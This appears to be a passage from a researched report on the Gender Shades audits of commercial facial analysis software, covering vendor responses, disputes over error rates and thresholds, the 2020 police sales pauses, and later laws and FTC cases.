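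Microsoft's published error rate for darker-skinned women, 1.52%, may leave out some failures. Four errors among the 271 women tested would be 1.48%, while the published rate fits four errors among 263 or 264. If that is how the rate was calculated, the product returned no label for seven or eight of these women. Counting those as failures would put the rate a little above 4%, still about a fifth of the earlier rate.

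Every product in the retest still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Buolamwini (2019) argued that a gap of a few percentage points still matters when a company applies the software to millions of people. At an error rate of 1.5%, a product that analyzes the faces of a million darker-skinned women mislabels 15,000 of them.

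### Data, committees and principles

Microsoft announced its new classifier on 26 June 2018. It said it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, started collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Microsoft claimed to have cut errors on darker-skinned men and women by a factor of up to 20 and errors on all women by a factor of nine. In the retest, errors on darker-skinned women fell fourteenfold, which broadly supports these claims.

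The announcement is also the best record of how Microsoft organised the work. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher who specialises in fairness, and her colleagues advised the product team on how to detect bias, diversify the training data and test a system before release. A manager on the product side credited them with helping to build a better dataset. Microsoft already employed Wallach and her colleagues, so the change was that the product's engineers worked with them.

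Raji and Buolamwini list broader changes after the audit. They date Microsoft's committee on AI and ethics in engineering and research, known as AETHER, to 29 March 2018, and IBM's "Principles for Trust and Transparency" to 30 May. Both companies also cited their membership in the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium, and offered their business customers educational material on fairness. Only Microsoft put much emphasis on whom it hired. In September 2018, IBM announced a tool to check AI software for unintended bias in decisions such as loan applications (Fortune, 2018).

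Most of these responses are hard to evaluate. A company can publish principles without changing a product, and both companies were under pressure over AI ethics from several sources in 2018. Wallach's work on the classifier is an exception because the retest measured the resulting product.

IBM's other large effort was a database of a million faces, released in 2019 to help researchers study the diversity of human faces. Puri told O'Brien that the company's "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini had informed it. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr under licences the photographers had chosen, but the people in them had no opportunity to agree to appear in a face recognition dataset. The auditors had not asked for this, but Buolamwini and Gebru's benchmark had exposed a shortage of darker-skinned faces in the industry's data, and collecting more faces without asking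 was the cheapest way to fix it.

### Did naming the vendors cause the changes?

Raji and Buolamwini attribute the improvements to the audit's design, particularly its naming of several competitors at once. Earlier auditors had often kept vendors anonymous, so the public did not know whom to pressure. Others had named a single company, so its rivals could watch without acting. When an audit names and ranks three rivals, each has to worry that the others will fix the problem first and announce it. The press is also likely to take more interest, because a comparison between famous companies makes a better story.

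The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is meant to support this account. The named vendors had improved, and in August 2018 the two unnamed ones looked much as the named ones had in 2017. Buolamwini told O'Brien that Amazon was "where their competitors were a year ago". For this to show an effect of the audit, one would need to know

effect of the audit = (improvement at the named vendors) − (improvement they would have made anyway)

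Researchers usually estimate the last term by measuring how much similar, unnamed vendors improved over the same period. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in May 2017, so that figure doesn't exist, and the retest is consistent with very different values for it. If Amazon's classifier had been wrong on half of the darker-skinned women at that time, no better than chance, it would have improved by 18.6 points without being named, slightly more than IBM's 17.7. If its error rate had instead been 31.4% all along, it would not have improved at all, and the audit would look very effective.

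Raji and Buolamwini concede that they cannot tell how fast the unnamed products were improving. Their data therefore cannot establish their conclusion that the audit was "much more effective" at reducing disparities in the named products than in the others.

Kairos is also an awkward comparison because its founder had written publicly about *Gender Shades* and said the subject mattered to him personally as a minority founder in the industry. Raji and Buolamwini chose the company for that reason. Kairos therefore knew about the findings and felt some pressure to act on them. Its classifier was still wrong on 22.5% of darker-skinned women six months later, so awareness alone may not have been enough, although Kairos was a small company with less money and data than IBM or Microsoft. With 271 women in the sample, the difference between 22.5% and IBM's 17.0% could well be chance. Only Microsoft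 and Face++ were clearly ahead of both unnamed vendors.

The two vendors the audit had not named also released updates soon afterwards, Kairos in October 2018 and Amazon in November, before the retest was public. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, AWS's general manager for AI, called Amazon's update the fourth significant version of a product then just over two years old. Vendors in this market replaced their models regularly, so a new version within 190 days is weak evidence that the audit had an effect. It matters more whether the audit changed what went into the new version.

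The audit probably explains little of what IBM changed, and less than it explains for the other vendors, even though IBM responded fastest, in 66 days. Before publication, the company told Buolamwini that it had been working on the new version for nine months. It would therefore have started in about May 2017, when she was still testing the old one. Puri told MIT News in *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the new model used half a million images and a different neural network, and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". He added that IBM had checked the model against her questions and her benchmark. The uneven improvement in the retest fits this account, since a general upgrade would reduce errors for all groups and need not help darker-skinned women most.

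The case for an effect on Microsoft is much stronger. Microsoft said its update responded to recent concerns about gender classification across skin tones, linked to the *Gender Shades* project, and described its work on that problem. It had six months between the notice and the release. Its claim to have "already taken steps" before publication leaves some doubt about the audit's effect, but general progress in the field would not by itself have led Microsoft to make an announcement about skin tone.

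Face++ released its new version one day after Microsoft released its own. No company can retrain and test a classifier overnight, so at most Face++ brought forward a release it had nearly finished. It did not explain its motives to the auditors, and its parent company, Megvii, did not answer messages from the Associated Press in April 2019.

Even for Microsoft, the evidence doesn't show whether rivalry or embarrassment prompted the changes. To learn whether naming one vendor works better than naming several, an auditor would need to name one in some markets and several in others. The ACLU named only Amazon in its July 2018 test, and Amazon responded mainly by disputing the method. But the ACLU wanted Amazon to stop selling the product to governments, which is a much larger request than improving a classifier.

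### Did the vendors fit the test?

A vendor can raise its benchmark score by training on the benchmark's photographs, or very similar ones, without improving its product much for customers. The auditors had withheld their 1,270 photographs, but the paper contained everything needed to rebuild the set, and IBM had built a replica before the study was public. Raji and Buolamwini raise this possibility and recommend retesting the products on a different set of faces with a similar balance.

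The results give some reason to doubt that fitting to the test explains the whole improvement, because IBM, the one vendor known to have reconstructed the test, did worst of the three. But Microsoft and Face++ could have collected the same portraits, and successful fitting would produce very low error rates like theirs. The retest shows that the products got better at official portraits of politicians from six countries. They probably also improved somewhat on other clear, frontal photographs of adults, but the retest did not measure this.

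Nobody can settle the matter now, because IBM no longer sells face analysis software and Microsoft has retired its gender classifier. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has also stopped distributing the original photographs. Its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European privacy law protects many of them. The League decided instead to release the answers the products gave in 2017, which other researchers can use to check the first study's arithmetic.

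### IBM's 3.46% and the auditors' 17%

IBM's written response included an error rate of 3.46% for the new version on darker-skinned women. Six months later the auditors measured 16.97%. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a US technology policy think tank, took the difference as a sign that the auditors had overstated the problem. (ITIF wrongly attributed the 16.97% to the first study, in which IBM's error rate on these women was 34.7%.)

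The two sides had counted different things. IBM counted only labels with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors again accepted every label.

There is a sound argument for IBM's method. The confidence score is part of the product's answer, and a careful customer for whom mistakes are serious will discard answers with low scores. An auditor who ignores the scores is therefore testing the product as a careless customer would use it.

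But a threshold can lower the error rate and still leave fewer people with correct labels. Suppose a customer runs the 271 darker-skinned women through the product and the threshold discards 68 of the labels. If seven of the remaining 203 are wrong, the error rate is 3.4%, close to IBM's figure, but only 196 of the women, or 72%, have correct labels. Without a threshold, the auditors' figure implies correct labels for 225 of them, or 83%. In the original study, IBM's product was often less confident about darker-skinned women, so a threshold could discard more of their labels and send them through a slower check that most lighter-skinned men avoid.

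An error rate measured with or without a threshold is usable if the vendor also states what share of each group's photographs it left out. Comparing one kind of rate with the other causes confusion. IBM later advertised a nearly tenfold fall in its error rate, and 34.7 divided by 3.46 is almost exactly ten. If that was the calculation, IBM compared the old product without a threshold to the new one with a threshold. The auditors used the same method for both products and found that the error rate had halved.

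### Amazon, the ACLU and the right threshold

Amazon had made a similar objection to the ACLU's July 2018 search of Congress, which used Rekognition's default threshold of 80%. An Amazon spokesperson told Route Fifty (*Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018) that 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guided police customers to set the threshold at 95% or higher. Wood then recommended 99%. Amazon repeated the test on a larger dataset and reported no misidentifications.

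Amazon's reply is a serious one, since the company could fairly say that the ACLU had shown what happens when a customer ignores Amazon's advice. But a result of zero false matches should be reported alongside the number of missed matches.

The ACLU's best answer was that the advice had been hard to find and kept changing. In June 2017, Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had published a guide to searching arrest photographs with Rekognition that set the threshold at 85%, so testing at 80% was not unreasonable. According to the ACLU (2018), Amazon then raised its recommended threshold from 95% to 99% in the two days after the test came out.

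The dispute depended on how customers used the software, which neither test could establish. In early 2019 Biometric Update reported that police had admitted they did not follow the recommendations. Chris Adzima, an analyst at the same sheriff's office, told O'Brien that his agency used Rekognition to list the most likely matches among about 350,000 arrest photographs and then left the decision to a person. A recommended threshold does little to protect the people on such a list.

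### Amazon's case against the retest

Amazon's reply to Raji and Buolamwini in January 2019 was longer and angrier. Wood called their paper misleading and made three main objections.

One objection was that the retest measured gender classification, which is facial analysis, not facial recognition. Wood wrote that the two rely on entirely different technology and training data. The auditors had invited this objection by stating that their aim was to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". ITIF added that newspapers had presented the results as a finding about police searches, although the police had no substantial use for gender classifiers.

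Wood also objected to the version of Rekognition that was tested. Raji and Buolamwini ran their tests in August 2018, and Amazon released a major update in November, two months before they published. Amazon's documentation advised customers to use a confidence threshold of at least 99% wherever a wrong label could harm the person in the picture, but the auditors had not applied one.

Amazon offered two tests of its own. In the first, it ran the new version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender. In the second, it searched for parliamentarians' faces among the million photographs of the MegaFace collection and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold.

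With 1,000 women in a group, the gender test was large enough to clearly reveal an error rate near 31%. Amazon reported no such rate, so either the November version was far better, or Amazon had discarded the doubtful labels, or its photographs were easier for the product. Outsiders could not tell which, because Amazon published neither the photographs nor the threshold for this test. The MegaFace search is harder to interpret, because a collection with few darker-skinned women offers few chances to confuse one with another, and Amazon again gave no figure for missed matches.

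Buolamwini's reply, as Biometric Update reported it, focused on these omissions and on what customers do in practice. She said that without a demographic breakdown of Amazon's photographs, nobody could judge whether its product was biased. She added that a product can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that NIST research had found that users often keep the default settings. She also asked how many customers had moved to the November version, since some would still be using the old one.

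Amazon and the auditors both have a point about the version tested. The retest accurately described what Amazon was selling in August 2018, but it was a poor guide to what the company was selling when the headlines appeared. The auditors could have reduced the problem by testing again shortly before they published.

It is less clear how much warning Amazon had than it was for the companies in the first study. O'Brien reported that Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. But Wood complained that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to discuss the results. Buolamwini told O'Brien she had not expected a reaction "quite so hostile".

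### The researchers' open letter

In late March 2019, a group of AI researchers published an open letter defending the auditors. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported 26 signatories, including Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, and Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* put the number at about 45.

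The signatories responded directly to Wood's distinction between tasks, writing that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", especially when police use the technology, O'Brien reported. Buolamwini had given the reason a year earlier, when she told MIT News that developers use the same data-centric techniques to guess a person's gender as to identify a suspect. A company with few darker-skinned women in one product's training data had probably not collected a balanced set for the other.

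This is a reason to test Rekognition's face matching, but it does not show how accurate that matching is. Amazon was right that a 31% error rate in gender classification does not translate into any particular rate of false matches. The concern proved well founded for the industry as a whole that December, when NIST found demographic differences in most of the recognition algorithms it tested, though Amazon's was not among those tested. Facial analysis was also relevant to policing. In her testimony to Congress, Buolamwini cited an investigation by the news site The Intercept, which reported that IBM had equipped the New York police with tools for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair.

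Both Amazon and Adzima relied on a human reviewer. The letter's signatories also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves, VentureBeat reported. An officer who sees a list of likely matches may stop looking for other suspects. The signatories also objected to software that sorts everyone into male or female, and cited research on the harm this does to transgender people.

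The signatories called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, rather than to improve its gender classifier. They wrote that no law or required standard ensured that Rekognition would be used without infringing civil liberties.

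## From test results to sales pauses and laws

In spring 2019, researchers asked Amazon in an open letter to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Amazon continued selling it to them until June 2020, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted their face products within four days of one another. By then, San Francisco and several other cities had barred their own agencies from using facial recognition, and Washington State had passed a law requiring vendors to let outsiders test it. Campaigners and legislators cited the audits throughout this period, but how much the audits contributed differs from one decision to the next.

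### Who used the figures

The campaign against Rekognition began before anyone had audited it. In June 2018 Orlando's police department let its pilot contract with Amazon lapse. Detrick (2018), in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*, reported that civil liberties groups and some Amazon investors had criticised the programme because they feared mass surveillance. The ACLU tested the product in July, and Raji and Buolamwini tested it in August.

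*Gender Shades* gave the campaigners a second argument. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and civil rights groups cited it to Axon, which makes police body cameras. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. All of them used a test of gender classification as evidence about police face recognition. Amazon later objected to this inference, which the press often made too. When IBM left the market in 2020, Consumer Reports described the study's figure of almost 35% as IBM's error rate when "identifying" darker-skinned women.

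Some of Amazon's shareholders also proposed that the board prohibit sales of the technology to government agencies unless it concluded that the technology posed no actual or potential risk to civil and human rights, according to the ACLU. Shareholders rejected the proposal in May 2019, with about 2.4% in favour. Further shareholder proposals about Rekognition and surveillance failed at the annual meeting on 27 May 2020. Amazon's own workers also pressed the company to stop selling the technology to government agencies, partly because it could misidentify people with darker skin, according to the Associated Press article *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*.

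In Congress, 28 legislators had a personal interest in the subject because of the ACLU's test. One of them, Senator Edward Markey, later introduced a bill to halt federal use of the technology. Buolamwini presented the audits to a House committee in May 2019. In October she presented them to Massachusetts legislators and said her research had found large skin type and gender bias in products from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon (Buolamwini, 2019).

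### Three announcements in four days

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States and abroad. The three companies made their announcements between 8 and 11 June.

| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Police use of its facial recognition | Sales of facial recognition to police |
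| For whom | All customers | Police | Police departments in the United States |
| For how long | No end date | One year | Until a national law exists |
| Exceptions and gaps | Support for existing clients; anything not "general purpose" | Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | No firm commitment on federal agencies |

IBM's sales halt was the broadest and the only one to cover facial analysis. IBM (2020) announced it to five members of Congress in a letter mainly about police reform, training and education. The letter did not define the "general purpose" software it covered. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020) carried a report that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* relayed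 an Axios report that existing clients would keep their support.

Amazon announced its pause in a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. It said that three organisations, Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics, could keep using the product, and that it hoped a year would give Congress time to make rules. It did not define "police". Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2020) that the pause was "nothing more than a public relations stunt" and predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving the software and lobbying for weak regulation.

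Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made his commitment in a video interview. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) quotes him as wanting a national law "grounded in human rights" before Microsoft would sell facial recognition to US police departments. Microsoft was not supplying any US police department at the time, so it lost no existing business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). When an interviewer later pressed Smith about federal law enforcement, he promised only that Microsoft would not provide the technology where it would lead to bias against women and minorities, according to FedScoop.

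### What became of the promises

IBM's qualifier turned out to matter. Wilding found in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the company signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office in 2023 for a biometric matching platform. The platform starts with fingerprints, then adds face matching for immigration officials and finally for the police. It compares one face with a database of many, a kind of system that IBM had described in September 2020 as the one "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". IBM responded that the platform was not general-purpose, could not take in video and so could not pick faces out of a crowd. That is consistent with the wording of the 2020 letter, but a reader would hardly have expected IBM to build a police face-matching system three years later. TechSpot reported that IBM had taken down its web post about the letter in early 2022.

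In May 2021, shortly before its one-year pause was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice" without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon had already narrowed the pause, which its original post had applied to police use in general. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms of service. A copy from 24 June 2020 does not mention the moratorium, but from 26 June, sixteen days after the announcement, the terms limit it to police use of face comparison in criminal investigations.

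The narrower wording mattered in January 2024, when a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The inventory mentioned searching images for nudity, weapons and explosives, but not faces, and the FBI would not say which Rekognition functions it had. When Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, Amazon repeated that it applied to "police departments".

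The wording was still in force in the terms AWS updated on 11 May 2026, with an exemption for finding missing persons. Those terms also require any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations to have a trained person examine the evidence and decide, and to tell the public how it uses the system. These conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium already stopped every such agency. The most likely explanation is that Amazon does not count federal investigators as police departments.

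In a dispute that remains unresolved, Charles Forrest, a former AWS account manager, accused Amazon of selling Rekognition to UK police, and Amazon denied it. Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* cites *Financial Times* reporting that UK police kept using the software after the announcement, and points out that Amazon never publicly promised to close existing police accounts.

Microsoft went further than its promise. On 21 June 2022 it announced that its face service would stop inferring emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It closed these functions to new customers that day and let existing customers use them until 30 June 2023, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. It kept them for its own accessibility software, such as an app for blind people. Customers would also have to apply to use facial recognition and state their purpose.

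Microsoft has since relaxed part of that retirement. A May 2026 copy of its documentation, *What is the Azure Face service?*, lists only emotion and gender as retired. Age and the other traits are "limited", and customers with a "responsible use case" can request them by email. Customers must still accept a ban on use by or for US police departments before they can set up the service. In 2024 Microsoft also extended its restrictions to the OpenAI models it hosts. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, no police force anywhere may use those models for real-time face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras.

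These promises have lasted longer than their critics expected. But they removed few systems from police stations because most US police departments buy from lesser-known firms, as The Independent noted in 2021.

### Were the audits the cause?

The protests explain why all three companies acted within 17 days of Floyd's murder. Until then, none had pulled out of police sales over the audits, although *Gender Shades* had been public for 28 months, the ACLU's test for almost two years and NIST's study for six months. Smith had declined to support a police moratorium when Buolamwini asked him at Davos in January 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*.

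The companies' own statements support the same conclusion. In his letter, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, named George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor but no audit. He also wrote that vendors and users should test AI for bias and that such testing should be "audited and reported", a position that IBM's experience in 2018 probably influenced. Amazon mentioned neither the protests nor any research. Bekker (2020) reported that Smith spoke after critics had spent the week asking why Microsoft had not followed its rivals. Competition over reputation therefore probably played a part here, as Raji and Buolamwini had argued it did in the product updates.

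Stopping sales also cost the companies little. Microsoft had no police customers to lose. A person familiar with IBM's decision told CNBC that its facial recognition business did not bring in significant revenue. Amazon had more to give up, but only two of its US law enforcement customers, in Orlando and Washington County, had become widely known, and Orlando had already left.

The marchers' demands were about policing as a whole, and technology firms sold the police many other products, so the protests do not explain why the companies chose facial recognition. Published error rates had already linked this product to racial bias, and campaigners had spent two years using them to support a specific demand. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* cited both the protests and the study of errors in classifying the gender of people with darker skin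 to explain the pause. The digital rights group Access Now credited years of pressure from civil society and investors, in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

Amazon's home camera business, Ring, is a rough comparison. Campaigners also objected to its partnerships with police departments, but nobody had published error rates by race for a doorbell camera, and Amazon kept the partnerships going that summer. A single comparison is weak evidence, especially since Ring was a bigger business, but it fits the view that the protests made the companies act and the audits helped determine what they gave up.

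In its 2022 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before a vote, Amazon linked the moratorium to "extensive discussions" with customers, researchers, policymakers and civil society groups. Amazon was defending its record to investors, so the statement is weak evidence of why it adopted the moratorium in 2020.

There is stronger evidence that academics influenced Microsoft's retirement of gender and emotion inference, which came two years later with no comparable protests. Microsoft wrote that it had worked with researchers inside and outside the company. Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*, described the decision as an acknowledgement of criticisms that activists and academics had made for years. The company cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the risk that customers would use inferred traits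 to stereotype people or deny them services. These reasons are close to what Raji and colleagues had argued in February 2020, that gender classification can do harm even when the answer is correct. Microsoft did not cite the error gap, which it had nearly closed by 2018 in response to the audit.

### City bans and state laws

San Francisco barred its agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. These bans grew out of an existing privacy campaign. In 2016, before Buolamwini and Gebru's tests, the ACLU had launched Community Control Over Police Surveillance to make police get elected councils' approval for surveillance equipment. San Francisco's ordinance regulated surveillance technology in general but singled out facial recognition for a ban, on the grounds that it would worsen racial injustice and threaten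 people's freedom from constant government monitoring. Somerville's gave lower accuracy on women, young people and people of colour as one of its reasons. Research on error rates therefore influenced the wording of at least one ban, but the objection to surveillance did not depend on it.

More places acted after the protests. Boston banned city use in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, went further that September by also barring private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. Vermont barred police use in 2020, and Maine allowed only narrow exceptions from 2021. Massachusetts, whose legislators had heard from Buolamwini, required only that police normally obtain a court order. Older state laws predate the audits. Illinois, for example, has required consent to collect face data since 2008.

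Several restrictions did not last. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras took effect in January 2020 and expired in January 2023. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crime in July 2022. Virginia passed a near-ban on local police use in 2021, then replaced it a year later with a law allowing use under certain conditions.

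Raji and colleagues had warned against conditions like Virginia's. They objected to several proposed laws that would make results from *Gender Shades* or NIST's benchmarks a condition for approving a product or lifting a moratorium, arguing that audits with such a narrow scope could not certify a product as safe. Virginia requires police to use an algorithm that has scored at least 98% on true matches in NIST's tests. That threshold limits missed matches, but NIST had found the largest differences between groups in false matches. The law also requires "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, without setting a figure.

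### Washington's testing clause

Washington State tried to require outside testing by law. In December 2018, Smith had called for laws requiring companies to open their products to third-party tests and suggested an API for the purpose, as Sophos reported. Two months later he told Insurance Journal (2019) that opposing such tests was "like an automobile company objecting to testing of airbags". But Amazon asked the sponsor of a Washington bill for clarifications and changes to the testing provisions, according to IAPP's *Microsoft supports Washington state facial-recognition bill*.

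The legislature passed a law in March 2020, and it took effect on 1 July 2021. The testing clause, Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050* (2020), works through government purchasing:

1. A state or local agency that deploys facial recognition must require its vendor to provide an API, or another technical means of the vendor's choosing, for "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups.
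2. The groups include those defined by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender, age or disability.
3. If a test finds "material unfair performance differences", the vendor has 90 days from receiving the results to develop and implement a plan to reduce them.
4. For that purpose the vendor must receive the test's methods and data in enough detail to reproduce it in full.

The vendor does not have to disclose proprietary data or expose itself to a greater risk of cyberattack. But it is responsible for limiting those risks, so it cannot simply cite them to refuse access.

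This goes well beyond what Buolamwini and Gebru had in 2017. They could test a product only because the vendor happened to sell it to anyone with an account, and no vendor had to respond. Ninety days is also demanding. Of the three vendors in the original audit, only IBM released a new classifier that quickly.

*Gender Shades* withheld its photographs, but under the clause, an auditor who wants to trigger the 90-day duty in Washington has to hand over the data, and the vendor can then fit its product to those faces. Using new photographs for each retest would solve this problem at some expense. Privacy is harder to protect if the photographs show people who never agreed to let a face recognition company have them.

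The law also does not define "material" or "unfair". Suppose a test finds a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for one group and 1 in 2,000 for another. The second rate is five times the first, but the difference is only 0.04 percentage points. In a search through 10,000 strangers, a person in the first group would have at least one false match about 63% of the time, and a person in the second more than 99% of the time. A vendor could call the gap trivial and a tester could call it severe, both using correct figures. A separate provision requires agencies to explain how they will address independently determined error rates above 1%, but both of these rates, counted per comparison, are far below that threshold.

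Enforcement is the clause's greatest weakness. Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* pointed out that the clause provides no mechanism for dealing with an inadequate response to a test. Individuals cannot sue under the law, and the clause does not fund anyone to run the tests. The ACLU and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs both opposed it, for more or less opposite reasons, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. The clause was still law in 2026.

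This decision has the clearest documented link to the audits of any described here. Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* (2020) justified the testing requirement by citing both NIST's study and *Gender Shades*, and argued that buyers cannot reward accurate products unless third parties can test them. The statute also lists "skin tone" alongside race, which suggests the same influence, since Buolamwini and Gebru had made that distinction central to their work. The governor signed the law on 31 March 2020, before Floyd's murder, so the murder could not have influenced it.

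Commercial interest clearly played a part. Microsoft had improved its own products and could expect to do well in tests. It also wanted a law that regulated facial recognition rather than banning it, and praised Washington for getting past the argument over bans. One of the two legislators it thanked, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a Microsoft employee. The audit was the reason for the testing clause, but much of the political support came from Microsoft, which the audit had embarrassed two years earlier.

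### Bills that failed in Congress

The Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019 would have required consent for many commercial uses and, as in Washington, an API for independent testing. Other bills would have made companies assess automated systems for bias or kept biometric technology out of public housing. After Floyd's murder, House Democrats included limits on federal use of facial recognition in their police reform bill, among them a ban on its use with body-worn cameras, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. The House passed the bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never passed it. Markey's bill, introduced in June 2020, would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and withheld some grants from police forces that kept it. He and his allies reintroduced it in later sessions without success.

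Amazon had paused for a year to give Congress time to pass a law, but when that year was nearly over, Congress was nowhere near passing one, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. Microsoft had said its restriction would last until a national law existed, and with no such law, it has stayed in place for more than six years.

### The Federal Trade Commission's two cases

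Without a federal statute on facial recognition, the FTC used its general power against unfair and deceptive business practices. It brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that was a customer of the technology's developers. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC's December 2023 complaint alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had added poor-quality pictures to its database, and had acted on thousands of false matches. According to the complaint, staff followed customers around, searched them or accused them in front of others, and false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian areas. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the photographs and any algorithms it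 had built from them.

IntelliVision, a software vendor, had advertised facial recognition free of gender and racial bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this and had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it had claimed. The FTC drew on NIST's published results, in which the company's algorithms were not among the hundred most accurate and had error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The settlement, which became final in January 2025, imposed no fine but bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing to support them.

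Outside testing had a more direct effect in the second case, against IntelliVision. NIST could not require the company to fix anything, but it published results under the company's name, which gave the FTC evidence against its advertising. Such a case depends on the vendor having made a false claim. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that admits its error gap or doesn't mention it. The Rite Aid case rested on the retailer's own conduct, which Reuters had exposed in July 2020, and would have been possible without any of the audits.

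### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates biometric systems by use. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited:

- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
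- live facial recognition by police in public places, unless they are searching for certain victims, preventing a serious threat or looking for suspects in listed serious crimes, and normally only with prior authorisation.

Gender is not on the list of forbidden inferences, so the Act does not prohibit the kind of product that *Gender Shades* tested. Such a classifier probably falls into the "high-risk" category, along with most remote identification and with emotion recognition outside work and education. Makers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, document their systems' accuracy and provide for human oversight. For biometric systems, an outside body must also check compliance unless the maker has followed recognised European standards. Under the Act, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December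 2027 at the latest.

In Europe, the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI, which led to the EU's AI Act, cited *Gender Shades* as an example of gender and racial bias in facial analysis. The Act's prohibitions have other origins, mainly European data protection law and campaigns against biometric surveillance, and they would apply even to a perfectly accurate live recognition system. The requirement that makers of high-risk systems check their data for bias is much closer to what Buolamwini and Gebru had asked of the industry.

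## What the audits failed to reach

By October 2019, Microsoft's and Amazon's products could classify the gender of a clearly photographed face almost perfectly, regardless of skin colour. But nobody had publicly audited the products' other functions, and most police forces bought face recognition from other companies. Some of the changes vendors made after the audits also caused new problems.

### Accurate on gender, inaccurate on age

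Raji, Gebru and four colleagues built a benchmark called CelebSET to test several functions of face analysis products. It contained ten smiling and ten unsmiling photographs of each of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups in *Gender Shades*. In October 2019 they ran it through products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. The products had to classify gender, estimate age to within eight years, name the celebrity, recognise a smile and find the face in an uncropped picture.

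The table, from *Saving Face* by Raji and colleagues, gives the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served group, in percentage points. (For finding faces, the measure is average precision, a related score.)

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
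| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

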